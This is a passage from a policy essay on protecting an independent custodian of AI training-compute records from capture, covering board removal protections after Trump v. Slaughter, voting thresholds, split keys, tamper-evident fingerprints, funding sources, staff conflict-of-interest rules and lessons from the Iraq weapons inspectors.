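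A custodian might give an outside group a vote on the board and let it inspect a sample of past decisions, but not every compute record, because full access would make the group another possible source of leaks. One group would probably not be enough. A privacy group would watch for over-disclosure, while a group worried about AI accidents would look for missing training runs and might not mind if the records were shared widely.

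The law professor Rachel Barkow argued in 2010 that removal protection and similar devices are only part of what insulates an agency from capture. Members who cannot be fired may still yield to an industry if the agency depends on it for money, staff or information, so she also looked at funding, limits on later employment, and an agency's ability to produce and publish its own information. A custodian's board would need similar rules for its staff.

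The US Constitution also limits who can appoint board members. Congressional leaders once chose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that members chosen that way could not enforce the law. An American custodian with power over developers would face the same objection if universities or party leaders filled its seats. Other places have more freedom. The European Parliament and the Council jointly appoint the European Data Protection Supervisor, who inspected Europol's checks on the SWIFT programme. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor.

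### How the Oversight Board lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which assessed the phone-records programme, shows how such protections can fail. It reviews how American security agencies handle personal data but doesn't keep the data itself. It has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and needs a quorum of three members to act. The president appoints members with the Senate's approval. They serve six-year terms and may stay for up to a year afterwards, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The law that created the Board has no provision for removing members.

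On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, giving them two days to resign or be removed. Both refused and lost their posts within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The third Democrat also lost her seat. One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

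In September 2023 the Board had split three to two over Section 702, the surveillance power that covers foreigners abroad. The three members in the majority recommended that a court approve searches for Americans' data, and they were the three who later lost their seats. They were also the Board's only Democrats, so their views on surveillance may not have been the reason.

In April 2026, when Section 702 was about to expire, the Board's staff published a study of it. The title pages of PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) list Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the staff largely praised the programme's value and that civil liberties groups questioned the validity of the findings. The staff may have been right about the programme, but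 nobody was left on the Board to write a dissent, as members had done in 2023.

The Board had shrunk to one member before, in 2017, with a very different result. Its former chairman, David Medine, said it could no longer conduct business, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate* explains that a majority had to approve each report, so the staff could only prepare background memos for later use. Members had left that time rather than being fired, but a president can disable a board just as thoroughly by being slow to name successors. President Obama had taken nearly two years to start naming the Board's members.

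A custodian's founding rules should specify what happens when too few board members remain for a quorum. The safest arrangement is probably to stop discretionary transfers of records while reports of training runs clearly above the threshold continue automatically. An outside party then couldn't suppress those reports by keeping seats empty, or keep particular seats empty so that the remaining members and staff would release records.

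### What removal protection is worth after *Slaughter*

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate them, ruling that Congress had meant the board to be independent and had implicitly protected its members from being fired at will. He wrote that unlimited power to fire them would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

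Six weeks later an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his order. It held in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use clear words to restrict the president's removal power, and that the Board's statute contained none. Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal for members of bodies that decide cases as a court would, but the Board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that their removal would leave the Board without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about two other boards and had still kept the removed officials out while their cases continued.

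The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a larger case about President Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The Commission's statute, unlike the Board's, expressly limited the grounds for removing members. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it set up independent commissions.

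The president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court did not fully define the executive power that brings an official under presidential control, but it included issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies on the government's behalf. It did not decide whether officials without any executive power can be protected from removal. On the same day, it ruled in favour of a governor of the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, about the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct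 historical tradition, which a new compute custodian would not have.

The Oversight Board's case appears to have been undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) was still urging the judges to defend the Board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. A few days later, a panel in Washington considered the removal of members from two little-known boards (Birle 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

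If an American custodian could order developers to hand over data and fine those who refused, it would exercise executive power, and the president could probably dismiss its board at will. If it only stored and analysed records, a clearly worded protection against dismissal might survive, but a government department would have to force developers to supply the data. Calling the custodian private would not settle whether the president could dismiss its board, because in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a nominally private, non-profit body that oversees company auditors as government officers.

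Congress can still set procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes, which would give members of the minority party a veto on a politically balanced board. But the president may leave the minority's seats empty, because a limit on one party's seats does not require anyone to fill the others. Heckman and Wagner (2026) report in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that by July 2026 the administration had sent the Senate only Republican nominees for the Postal Service's board, where the law allows no more than five governors from one party.

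### Counting votes on a nine-seat board

Imagine a board with nine seats. Industry has two, security agencies have two, and independent members have the other five. The industry members always vote as developers would like, and the security members as the agencies would like. An outside party has a 20% chance of swaying each independent member, separately from the rest. Independent members whom nobody sways follow the rules. The chance of swaying exactly *j* of them is:

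C(5, *j*) × 0.2<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.8<sup>5−*j*</sup>

C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of five. The probability for exactly three members is 10 × 0.008 × 0.64, or 5.12%. It is 0.64% for exactly four and 0.03% for all five.

Under simple majority rule, a decision needs five votes. If security agencies want to see a file that the rules protect, and the industry members oppose them, they need three independents to join their own two members. Their chance of getting them is 5.12% + 0.64% + 0.03%, or about 5.8%. If industry wants the same thing, the two blocs start with four votes and need only one independent. The chance that all five independents refuse is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, so the blocs succeed 67% of the time.

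| Votes needed to act | One bloc forces an action through | Both blocs force it through | One bloc blocks an action | Both blocs block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67% | 100% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| Five | 5.8% | 67% | 5.8% | 67% |
| Seven | 0.03% | 5.8% | 67% | 100% |

When the partisan blocs oppose each other, their votes merely cancel. If their four seats were removed and the five independents decided by majority, an outside party would still need three of the independents, so its chance would still be 5.8%. But if the blocs vote together, their seats raise the chance from 5.8% to 67%. Developers and agencies could supply their expertise just as well by speaking at meetings without voting.

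Giving one of the five independent seats to a public-interest member who never gives way would help somewhat, reducing a lone bloc's chance of success under majority rule from 5.8% to 2.7%. The two blocs together would still succeed 59% of the time, because they need only one of the other four independent members.

### Many votes to release, few to report

Requiring seven votes would make it harder for a bloc to push a decision through but easier to suppress a report. One bloc would need all five independents to pass a decision, which happens 0.03% of the time, and the two blocs together would succeed only 5.8% of the time. But if reporting a training run to the regulator also took seven votes, three members could stop it. Industry would then need to sway just one independent and would block the report 67% of the time.

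Releasing records and reporting a run can require different numbers of votes. Suppose release takes seven votes and reporting takes three. A developer that wants to keep its run from the regulator now needs seven members, including every independent, to vote against the report, so its chance of blocking it falls to 0.03%. The security agencies' chance of getting a protected file is also 0.03%.

The drawback of these voting rules is that they allow more needless reports and more blocked releases. Two industry members and one independent could send the regulator a needless report about a rival. This would cause some trouble, but the regulator would probably discover that the report was needless when it investigated. A seven-vote rule also lets industry block a proper release 67% of the time, which is tolerable if an agency with a good case can get a court order instead.

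A greater danger is that the regulator might pass the reports on. The two security members need only one independent member's vote to trigger a report, and they would get it 67% of the time. If the regulator then shared the report with colleagues in intelligence, an agency would have obtained with three votes information that should have required seven. The reports should therefore be short, perhaps giving only the developer's name, the dates and the estimated total. The law would also have to bar the regulator from sharing them, or require it to return to the board for seven votes first.

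The calculation also assumes that independent members are swayed separately, but a terrorist attack or a war scare might change all their minds at once. Suppose that the chance of swaying each of them is 13.3% in nine years out of ten and 80% in the tenth, a crisis year. The average is still 20%. But the security bloc would get its seven votes 33% of the time in a crisis year (0.8<sup>5</sup>), which makes the average over all years about 3.3%, roughly a hundred times the 0.03% in the table. Members might also lean the same way for more ordinary reasons, such as similar careers or the same briefing from the custodian's staff. Having different appointers fill the seats would reduce this everyday alignment but wouldn't help much in a war scare.

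And a board gets no vote on a binding legal order, which the head of records may have to obey in secret.

### Splitting the key

The custodian could encrypt its records so that staff who ignore a voting rule still cannot read them without the key. It could divide the key into nine shares, so that any seven rebuild it and six reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979.

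The simplest version needs two shares. Let the key be 12, and draw a sloping line that starts at a height of 12 and rises by 5 at every step. The first holder gets the line's height after one step, which is 17, and the second gets its height after two steps, 22. Together they can draw the line and follow it back to 12. With only the number 17, a holder could draw a line from any starting height. Further holders can receive further points on the same line. A curve that takes seven points to fix gives a seven-share key in the same way:

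height at *x* = key + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>6</sub>*x*<sup>6</sup>

The custodian picks *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>6</sub> at random. (Real systems use very large numbers and a clock-like arithmetic in which values wrap around, so that a share gives no hint of the key's size.)

The calculation is the same as for votes. Suppose there are five key holders, and an outside party has a 20% chance of persuading each one to give up a share and a 20% chance of persuading each one to withhold it.

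| Shares needed, out of five | Outside party opens the file | Outside party keeps it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% |

A custodian can again treat its two duties differently. It could encrypt the detailed records so that opening them takes four key shares, and put the totals that a regulator needs in a separate file that takes only two.

A split key could also stop a single manager from quietly obeying an overly broad order, because several people would have to take part. But it protects only the custodian's own copy. The provider still has its billing data, and an agency can send the provider an order too. Somebody at the custodian must also see the figures before encrypting them. Anyone present when the holders rebuild a key could copy it, so each month's file should have its own key.

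Lost shares are another risk. If four of a key's five shares are needed to read a file, losing any two makes it permanently unreadable. On the Oversight Board, three of the four members lost their posts within days. A custodian whose members held the shares would need sealed backups, and it could not leave all of them with the official who could dismiss the members.

### The Clipper chip's two key holders

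In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan for split keys on a national scale. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The makers would split this key into two 80-bit numbers, each held by a different organisation. Recovering the key would require both numbers, since either one alone revealed nothing about it.

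In February 1994 the administration named the two holders: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and an office of the Treasury. Both were in the executive branch, under the same president as the FBI. The Treasury also had its own investigators, since it then included the Secret Service and the customs service. The holders were to release their numbers when an agency certified that it had legal authority, so they had little to judge for themselves.

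If each holder had a 20% chance of improperly giving up its half of the key and they acted independently, the chance of losing both halves would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If one instruction from the White House could make both comply, the chance would stay near 20%. Critics made this point at the time, and in July 1994 Vice President Gore accepted that later systems should allow private key holders.

The plan never tested the holders' behaviour, because few people bought Clipper phones and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that a user could make the chip encrypt a call but replace the data investigators needed to identify its key with false data. A compute custodian would have a similar problem if a developer could send it false readings, however well it guarded its records.

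A scheme for compute records should keep the Clipper plan's split control but choose different holders. A court registry, an audit office that reports to the legislature, a university and a standards body in another country would all be harder to control with a single instruction. After *Slaughter*, two American agencies with separate boards may offer less separation than they seem to, because one president could replace the members of both.

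### Fingerprints that expose altered records

A split key keeps people from reading records but does not stop the custodian from changing them before encryption. The digital fingerprints described earlier can expose such changes, and publishing the fingerprints removes the need to trust whoever stores them.

The custodian would calculate a fingerprint for each record, join the fingerprints in pairs, calculate a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeat this until one remained for the whole day, a structure called a Merkle tree. It would publish that final fingerprint, which is short enough to fit on one line of a newspaper. If anyone later changed even a single chip-hour in a record, the day's records would no longer match the published fingerprint. To prove that a record was in the file that day, the custodian would need to show only the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level,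 or about 20 fingerprints for a million records. An investigator could therefore check one developer's entry without seeing anyone else's. If each day's fingerprint also included the one from the day before, nobody could rewrite an old entry without changing every fingerprint published since.

The secret random number in each fingerprint stops outsiders from guessing the record. Without it, someone who knew the form's layout could calculate the fingerprint for one chip-hour, two chip-hours and so on until one matched.

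Published codes don't reveal a run that nobody entered in the records. Receipts would let an honest provider prove that it had submitted a record missing from the custodian's file, but they would not help if the provider and the developer agreed to leave the run out.

One proposal is to take the fingerprints directly from the machines. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes simple devices called network taps that attach to a data centre's cables and fingerprint the traffic as it passes. The inspecting party receives only the signed fingerprints, and the data centre's owner keeps the original data. Inspectors later pick some of the fingerprints at random, and the owner must feed the matching originals into an isolated system that gives only answers in a form agreed beforehand.

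A custodian that worked this way would have very little to over-disclose, because an agency that seized all its files would get only a list of codes. Suppressing records would also be difficult, because a tap that stopped transmitting would be noticeable. Cankaya also proposes that several devices from separate suppliers calculate the same fingerprints and check each other's results, so that inspectors don't have to trust any one supplier.

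Random checks work well against large frauds. If a developer had falsified 1% of its records, 300 checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is roughly 5%. The same checks would almost certainly miss one false record in a million, but a 90-day training run on thousands of chips should leave far more than one record.

Cankaya designed the system for agreements between rival states such as the United States and China, and presents it as a draft for experts to criticise. It needs guards, cameras and inspections of the wiring. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%. He also warns that a software fault or stray bit flip may cause a mismatch, so the parties need a procedure for distinguishing these errors from cheating. Because the owner keeps the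 originals and could discard a record to hide cheating, the rules would have to treat a missing record as seriously as an altered one.

### A public register of chips

A custodian can also avoid over-disclosure by making some of its information public. Under one proposal, an international non-profit would keep a register of advanced AI chips and their owners that is public by default. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors.

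Chip makers would send the register an identifier for each new chip. Buyers would have to confirm each sale, so that a seller could not claim to have sold chips to a company that never received them. Cloud companies would register large rentals, while people who bought a few chips for video games would not have to register. To encourage compliance, makers might pay a deposit of about 5% of each chip's price, which the register would return in yearly instalments to the chip's registered owner at the time.

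Security agencies would gain nothing by pressing the register's staff for data that anyone could download. Hiding an entry would be riskier than in a closed file, because a rival, a journalist or a chip maker might notice that 20,000 chips were missing from it. Staff could still come under pressure over doubtful entries, such as those where a shell company might not be the true owner.

The main limitation of a public register of chip ownership is that it could show whether a company had enough chips for a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run, but not whether it had carried one out. Publishing usage as well would reveal to competitors when a new model was coming, and might show thieves or foreign militaries which buildings mattered most. Military chips would be a particular problem, since a government could refuse to list them and few outsiders could check. A workable compromise might be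 to publish who owns large groups of chips, without exact addresses, and protect the usage records with the voting rules and split keys.

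## Funding, hiring and conflict-of-interest rules

A developer or security agency that cannot win a vote on a custodian's board may still be able to threaten the custodian's budget or influence who works there. Rules on funding and staff can make both harder, though many also make it slower or more expensive to hire the experts a custodian needs.

### Who could cut off the money

A custodian could charge each company for keeping its records. The risk of capture is greatest when one company pays a large share of the fees and is free to leave. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. Senate investigators later criticised the office for deferring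 to the bank, and Congress abolished the office. The fees were probably not the only reason for the deference, but the office stood to lose them if the bank switched regulators.

If the law required developers to use a single custodian, they could not leave, but they could still pay late or dispute their bills. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that other fields typically consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A custodian would need at least seven developers paying equal fees to keep each one's share under 15%, and at least eleven to keep it under 10%. Few companies train leading models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit.

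If the government funds a custodian, politicians rather than developers have the power to cut its funding. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than 20 years, by ending the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Congress did not have to dismiss a director or show that any report was wrong. A developer could lobby for a similar cut, and the security agencies belong to the executive branch, which proposes the budget.

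In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) prefer to fund independent checks of AI systems through a compulsory levy. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. They base the proposal partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American companies. Companies must by law pay the board a fee, and those that refuse face legal action.

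A levy is harder to cut than an annual budget, but it can still be cut. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting board, though the Senate dropped that part. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can legally draw money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter, and that summer Congress almost halved the maximum the bureau could draw. A custodian should therefore receive its levy automatically, whatever its director asks for, and keep perhaps a year's spending in reserve.

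A custodian that costs $30 million a year and records 10 billion chip-hours in that time could cover its costs with a levy of 0.3 cents per chip-hour. A developer that used 130 million chip-hours, roughly enough for a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run on H100 chips, would pay about $390,000. But a levy on recorded use gives developers another reason to under-report. Charging companies for the chips they own would avoid this.

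A large enough endowment could replace yearly payments. A custodian that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $750 million to cover a budget of $30 million. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that initially received $130 million, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it still depends on Meta for more money. If a donor gave shares in an AI developer, the custodian would have a financial interest in that developer's success.

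Smaller gifts from many donors raise similar questions. According to The Decoder, the auditing institute AVERI, where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said these donors wanted more accountability, which is plausible, since they know their employers' weaknesses. Bak-Coleman (2026) is more suspicious, arguing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many AI evaluators are tied to the industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between organisations.

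Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and proposes that developers pool their money, with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A voluntary pool would be steadier only while the companies chose to pay.

| Source of money | Who could threaten it | How | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from recorded companies | The largest developers and compute providers | Paying late, disputing bills or moving to a rival custodian | A legal duty to use and pay one custodian |
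| Government budget | Legislators and the head of government | Cutting it or failing to renew it | Budgets that run for several years |
| Levy fixed by law | Whoever approves the spending, or a later legislature | Lowering the rate or blocking the spending | Automatic payment and a reserve |
| Endowment | The donor or the trustees | Withholding further gifts, or investing in AI companies | One irrevocable gift, with no AI shares |

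An automatic levy looks like the best of the four funding options, because anyone who wanted to stop it would have to change a law in public. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, mixes its sources, taking money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Mixing helps a custodian only if it can survive losing one source. If developers and a government each paid half of its budget, either could cripple it by withdrawing, unless it could run on the other half.

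### Cooling-off periods, rotation and pay

A cooling-off period stops staff from moving straight to a company they oversaw. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies, which would also cover moves to those companies' competitors.

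A one-year ban on custodian staff taking jobs at developers may do less to prevent favours than people expect. If a developer pays an analyst $500,000 a year more than the custodian does, and the analyst expects to stay for ten years, the move is worth $5 million and the ban removes only a tenth of that. But the ban does protect information, because what the analyst remembers about rivals' chip-hours loses much of its value within a year.

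Such rules can also make it harder for an agency to recruit. Charnock and colleagues warn of this but don't measure it. The best evidence comes from other fields. In a 2011 paper, the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states with and without such restrictions on utility commissioners, who regulate companies such as electricity suppliers. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain all of this.

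Officials also change their behaviour to escape the rules. Some US restrictions apply only to federal employees whose base salary exceeds a threshold. The economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found an unusually large number of salaries just below it. They estimated that in agencies with broad powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up around 5% of their pay to stay under the threshold. A custodian should therefore base its rule on which files a person handled, not on rank or salary.

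It could also pay people while they wait. If ten people left each year and each received $300,000, this would cost $3 million, a tenth of the budget in the earlier example. Higher salaries, which a levy can fund, would also help with recruitment. The accounting board paid its members more than $500,000 a year for much of its existence, far above ordinary government pay. Even so, a custodian is unlikely to match the best offers from developers.

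A less restrictive safeguard is to require staff to report job talks with a company and immediately hand its files to a colleague. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. A rule on job talks would apply during much of that year and would still let staff take the job.

Rotating analysts limits how familiar they become with the developers they oversee. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years. That would be too long for a custodian, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Charnock and colleagues point out that rotation sacrifices continuity and requires enough qualified people to take over. A custodian could assign two analysts to each developer and replace one every year, so that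 one of them always remembered the previous year's explanations.

### Experts who own shares in AI companies

Many of the people best able to read compute records have worked for AI developers, which paid them partly in shares. If an analyst held $3 million of a developer's shares and news of an unreported training run lowered their price by 2%, reporting the run would cost the analyst $60,000.

Brundage and colleagues faced this problem in designing audits of AI developers' safety and security. Their most demanding audits would use compute accounting to look for large training runs that a company had not disclosed, so the auditors would do some of the same work as a custodian. They propose these rules:

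- Lead auditors may not hold direct equity in the company they audit, and must disclose indirect conflicts.
- Other people on the audit must disclose any equity they hold, but may take part.
- Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees of AI companies may work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not as lead auditors.

They reject a complete ban because it could leave too few qualified auditors. They acknowledge that under their compromise, a lead auditor with no shares could serve as a front for a subcontractor who did the real work, and suggest that making lead auditors sign their findings would help. They note that employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

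The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its equity. This is stricter than the rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lets shareholders work on audits they do not lead. AEF-1 also rules out payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

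Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back. A custodian created by law would not need an invitation, so it would mostly avoid this last problem but not the others.

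Both sets of rules focus on shares in the company under examination. A custodian's staff would see every developer's records, so an analyst with shares in one developer could also profit by leaking a rival's data. The custodian should therefore ban or restrict staff from holding shares in any company its records cover, including compute providers.

A strict ban on financial ties to industry may drive staff away. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, banned its scientists from consulting for drug companies and limited the shares they could own. In a survey the following year, nearly 40% of those doing hands-on research said the rules had led them to look for other jobs or consider doing so. Some of them may never have left, and the lost consulting income may have mattered more to them than the limits on shares.

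A custodian could give recruits time to sell their shares in AI developers and assign them to work such as testing meters until they did. A blind trust, in which a manager invests someone's money without telling them where, would not remove the conflict of interest while the shares could not be sold, because the owner would know the trust still held them.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. These would let journalists and rival companies spot conflicts that an employer had missed. But a public register that included a custodian's junior staff could help a foreign intelligence service find people who are in debt or have access to valuable records. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the interests of board members and senior managers and have an outside ethics officer check everyone else's in private.

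### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

Secondment gives an overseer experts it could not otherwise afford, but their home employers can still influence them. The best-known failure involved the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Few people outside governments understood such weapons, so UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent and paid by governments. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

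The arrangement produced results, including the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. But in January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Iraq. In March the *Post* reported that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system and intercepted Iraqi military messages for years, without UNSCOM's knowledge. US officials said they had been helping the inspectors look for hidden weapons. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, such as locating Saddam Hussein.

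The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes and before the newspaper reports appeared. The reports supported Iraq's long-standing complaint about spying and made it harder to send UNSCOM back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
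| Employer | Mostly the governments that lent the experts | The UN, whose charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments |
| Recruitment | Depended on which governments offered people | From as many countries as possible, with UN training |
| Money | Government contributions at first, later Iraqi funds | 0.8% of Iraq's revenue from oil sales under UN supervision |
| Intelligence | Close cooperation with some governments | Governments could give information but would get none in return |

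Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, introduced the one-way rule for intelligence. Because UNMOVIC was funded from Iraqi oil exports, no single government could stop the inspections by withholding its contribution. In a year when Iraq exported 10 billion dollars' worth of oil, UNMOVIC's share would have been 80 million dollars. However, Iraq could reduce this income by selling less oil, and in 2002 it stopped exports for a month in an unrelated protest.

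The changes left UNMOVIC with less experience. Former UNSCOM inspectors complained that it had passed over veterans who knew how Iraq hid things. In November 2002 the *Post* reported that one new inspector had no specialised scientific degree and that the UN had not run a background check on him. UNMOVIC also had to train its recruits. Many of them kept their jobs at home until it called them up, so links to governments remained.

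Inspectors returned in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left. Most of the delay was due to Iraq's refusal to admit them rather than to the hiring rules. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing in March 2003, and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programmes, though it still had unanswered questions. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons either. UNMOVIC's new staff seem to have judged the situation fairly well, but their results do not show whether they would have found well-hidden weapons.

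No employment rule could stop governments spying on UNMOVIC from outside. Blix said in 2004 that he suspected the United States of bugging his home and office, though he had no proof.

The law would require companies to supply a compute custodian with data, while UNSCOM had to search a hostile country. But the custodian could face the same problem with lent experts, and the *Post*'s account suggests that lent technicians could pose a risk as well as analysts. Someone who installs a meter in a data centre could add a hidden connection that no analyst would notice.

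A custodian that needed lent experts could follow several rules:

- It should pay them itself, and for no longer than a year or two.
- They should train permanent staff or work on general methods, without seeing the files of their home employer or its rivals.
- No one lent by a security agency should answer legal orders, export data or maintain the equipment that collects it.
- A security agency could tell the custodian which companies looked suspicious, but would need a legal order to get records back.

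The last rule would copy Blix's, but an agency could still steer the custodian by choosing which suspicions to share. The custodian should therefore log every tip and continue its own random checks.

### Who gets a security clearance

A custodian may need staff with security clearances to read secret orders and check whether they are lawful. An executive agency normally decides who gets a clearance, which gives it some control over who can oversee its requests. American courts rarely interfere with these decisions. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to refuse a clearance.

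Withholding clearances can stop an investigation. In early 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office began to examine how department lawyers had approved the NSA's warrantless surveillance. It dropped the inquiry within months because its lawyers could not get the necessary clearances. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later testified that President Bush had personally denied them. The office received the clearances and resumed its inquiry in late 2007, under a new attorney general.

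An agency can also affect hiring without refusing anyone a clearance. Suppose a custodian has eight posts for people who will read secret orders. Ten candidates come from intelligence work and can transfer their existing clearances within two months, while ten from universities must wait ten months. If the custodian fills its posts as soon as it can, it will hire only former intelligence staff, even if the agency followed its normal procedure throughout.

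The custodian could reserve half the posts for people without an intelligence background, hire them early, and give them other work until they are cleared. The law could set a deadline for clearance decisions, require written reasons for a refusal, and let a judge review them. The custodian could also publish how many of its candidates each agency had rejected or delayed. If an agency still refused to clear enough people, a judge could examine the orders instead, since federal judges do not need clearances to read classified material in their cases. But the judge might need technical help to tell whether an export contained more data than an order required.

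### Applying company rules to security agencies

Most independence rules for AI evaluators deal with their ties to AI companies. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence, but the safeguards they describe mainly cover shares, client fees, consulting work and job moves between auditors and industry. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by AI companies, do other significant business with them or take payment that depends on what the evaluators find. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but leave political ones to further research.

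This emphasis makes sense for evaluators, who mostly depend on developers for access and money, but it would leave a large gap in a custodian's rules. For example, a candidate for head of records might have spent 15 years at the NSA and have a spouse who works for an intelligence contractor, but own no AI shares and never have worked for a developer. Under rules that cover only AI companies, this candidate would have no conflict of interest, even though the job would include deciding how to answer the NSA's orders.

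Organisations can have the same kind of tie. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, among the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum. That tie may matter little when RAND tests a company's model for dangerous abilities, but it would matter a great deal if RAND audited a custodian's transfers to the Pentagon.

A custodian could extend many of the rules by adding security agencies and their contractors to the list of interested organisations. Staff would then have to report job talks with them, wait before joining them, and stay out of decisions about former employers for a fixed time. A limit on the share of revenue from one client could apply to outside auditors too, counting all security agencies as one client. Under a 10% limit, an auditor that earned 40% of its revenue from security agencies would exceed the limit even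 if no agency supplied more than 8%.

Former intelligence officers may have ties with no close equivalent in business. They may have a lifelong duty to submit their writing to their old agency for review before publication, and some may still serve in the military reserves. The custodian should ask about both. A public register would not work for someone whose past employment is secret, but that person could make a confidential declaration to a judge.

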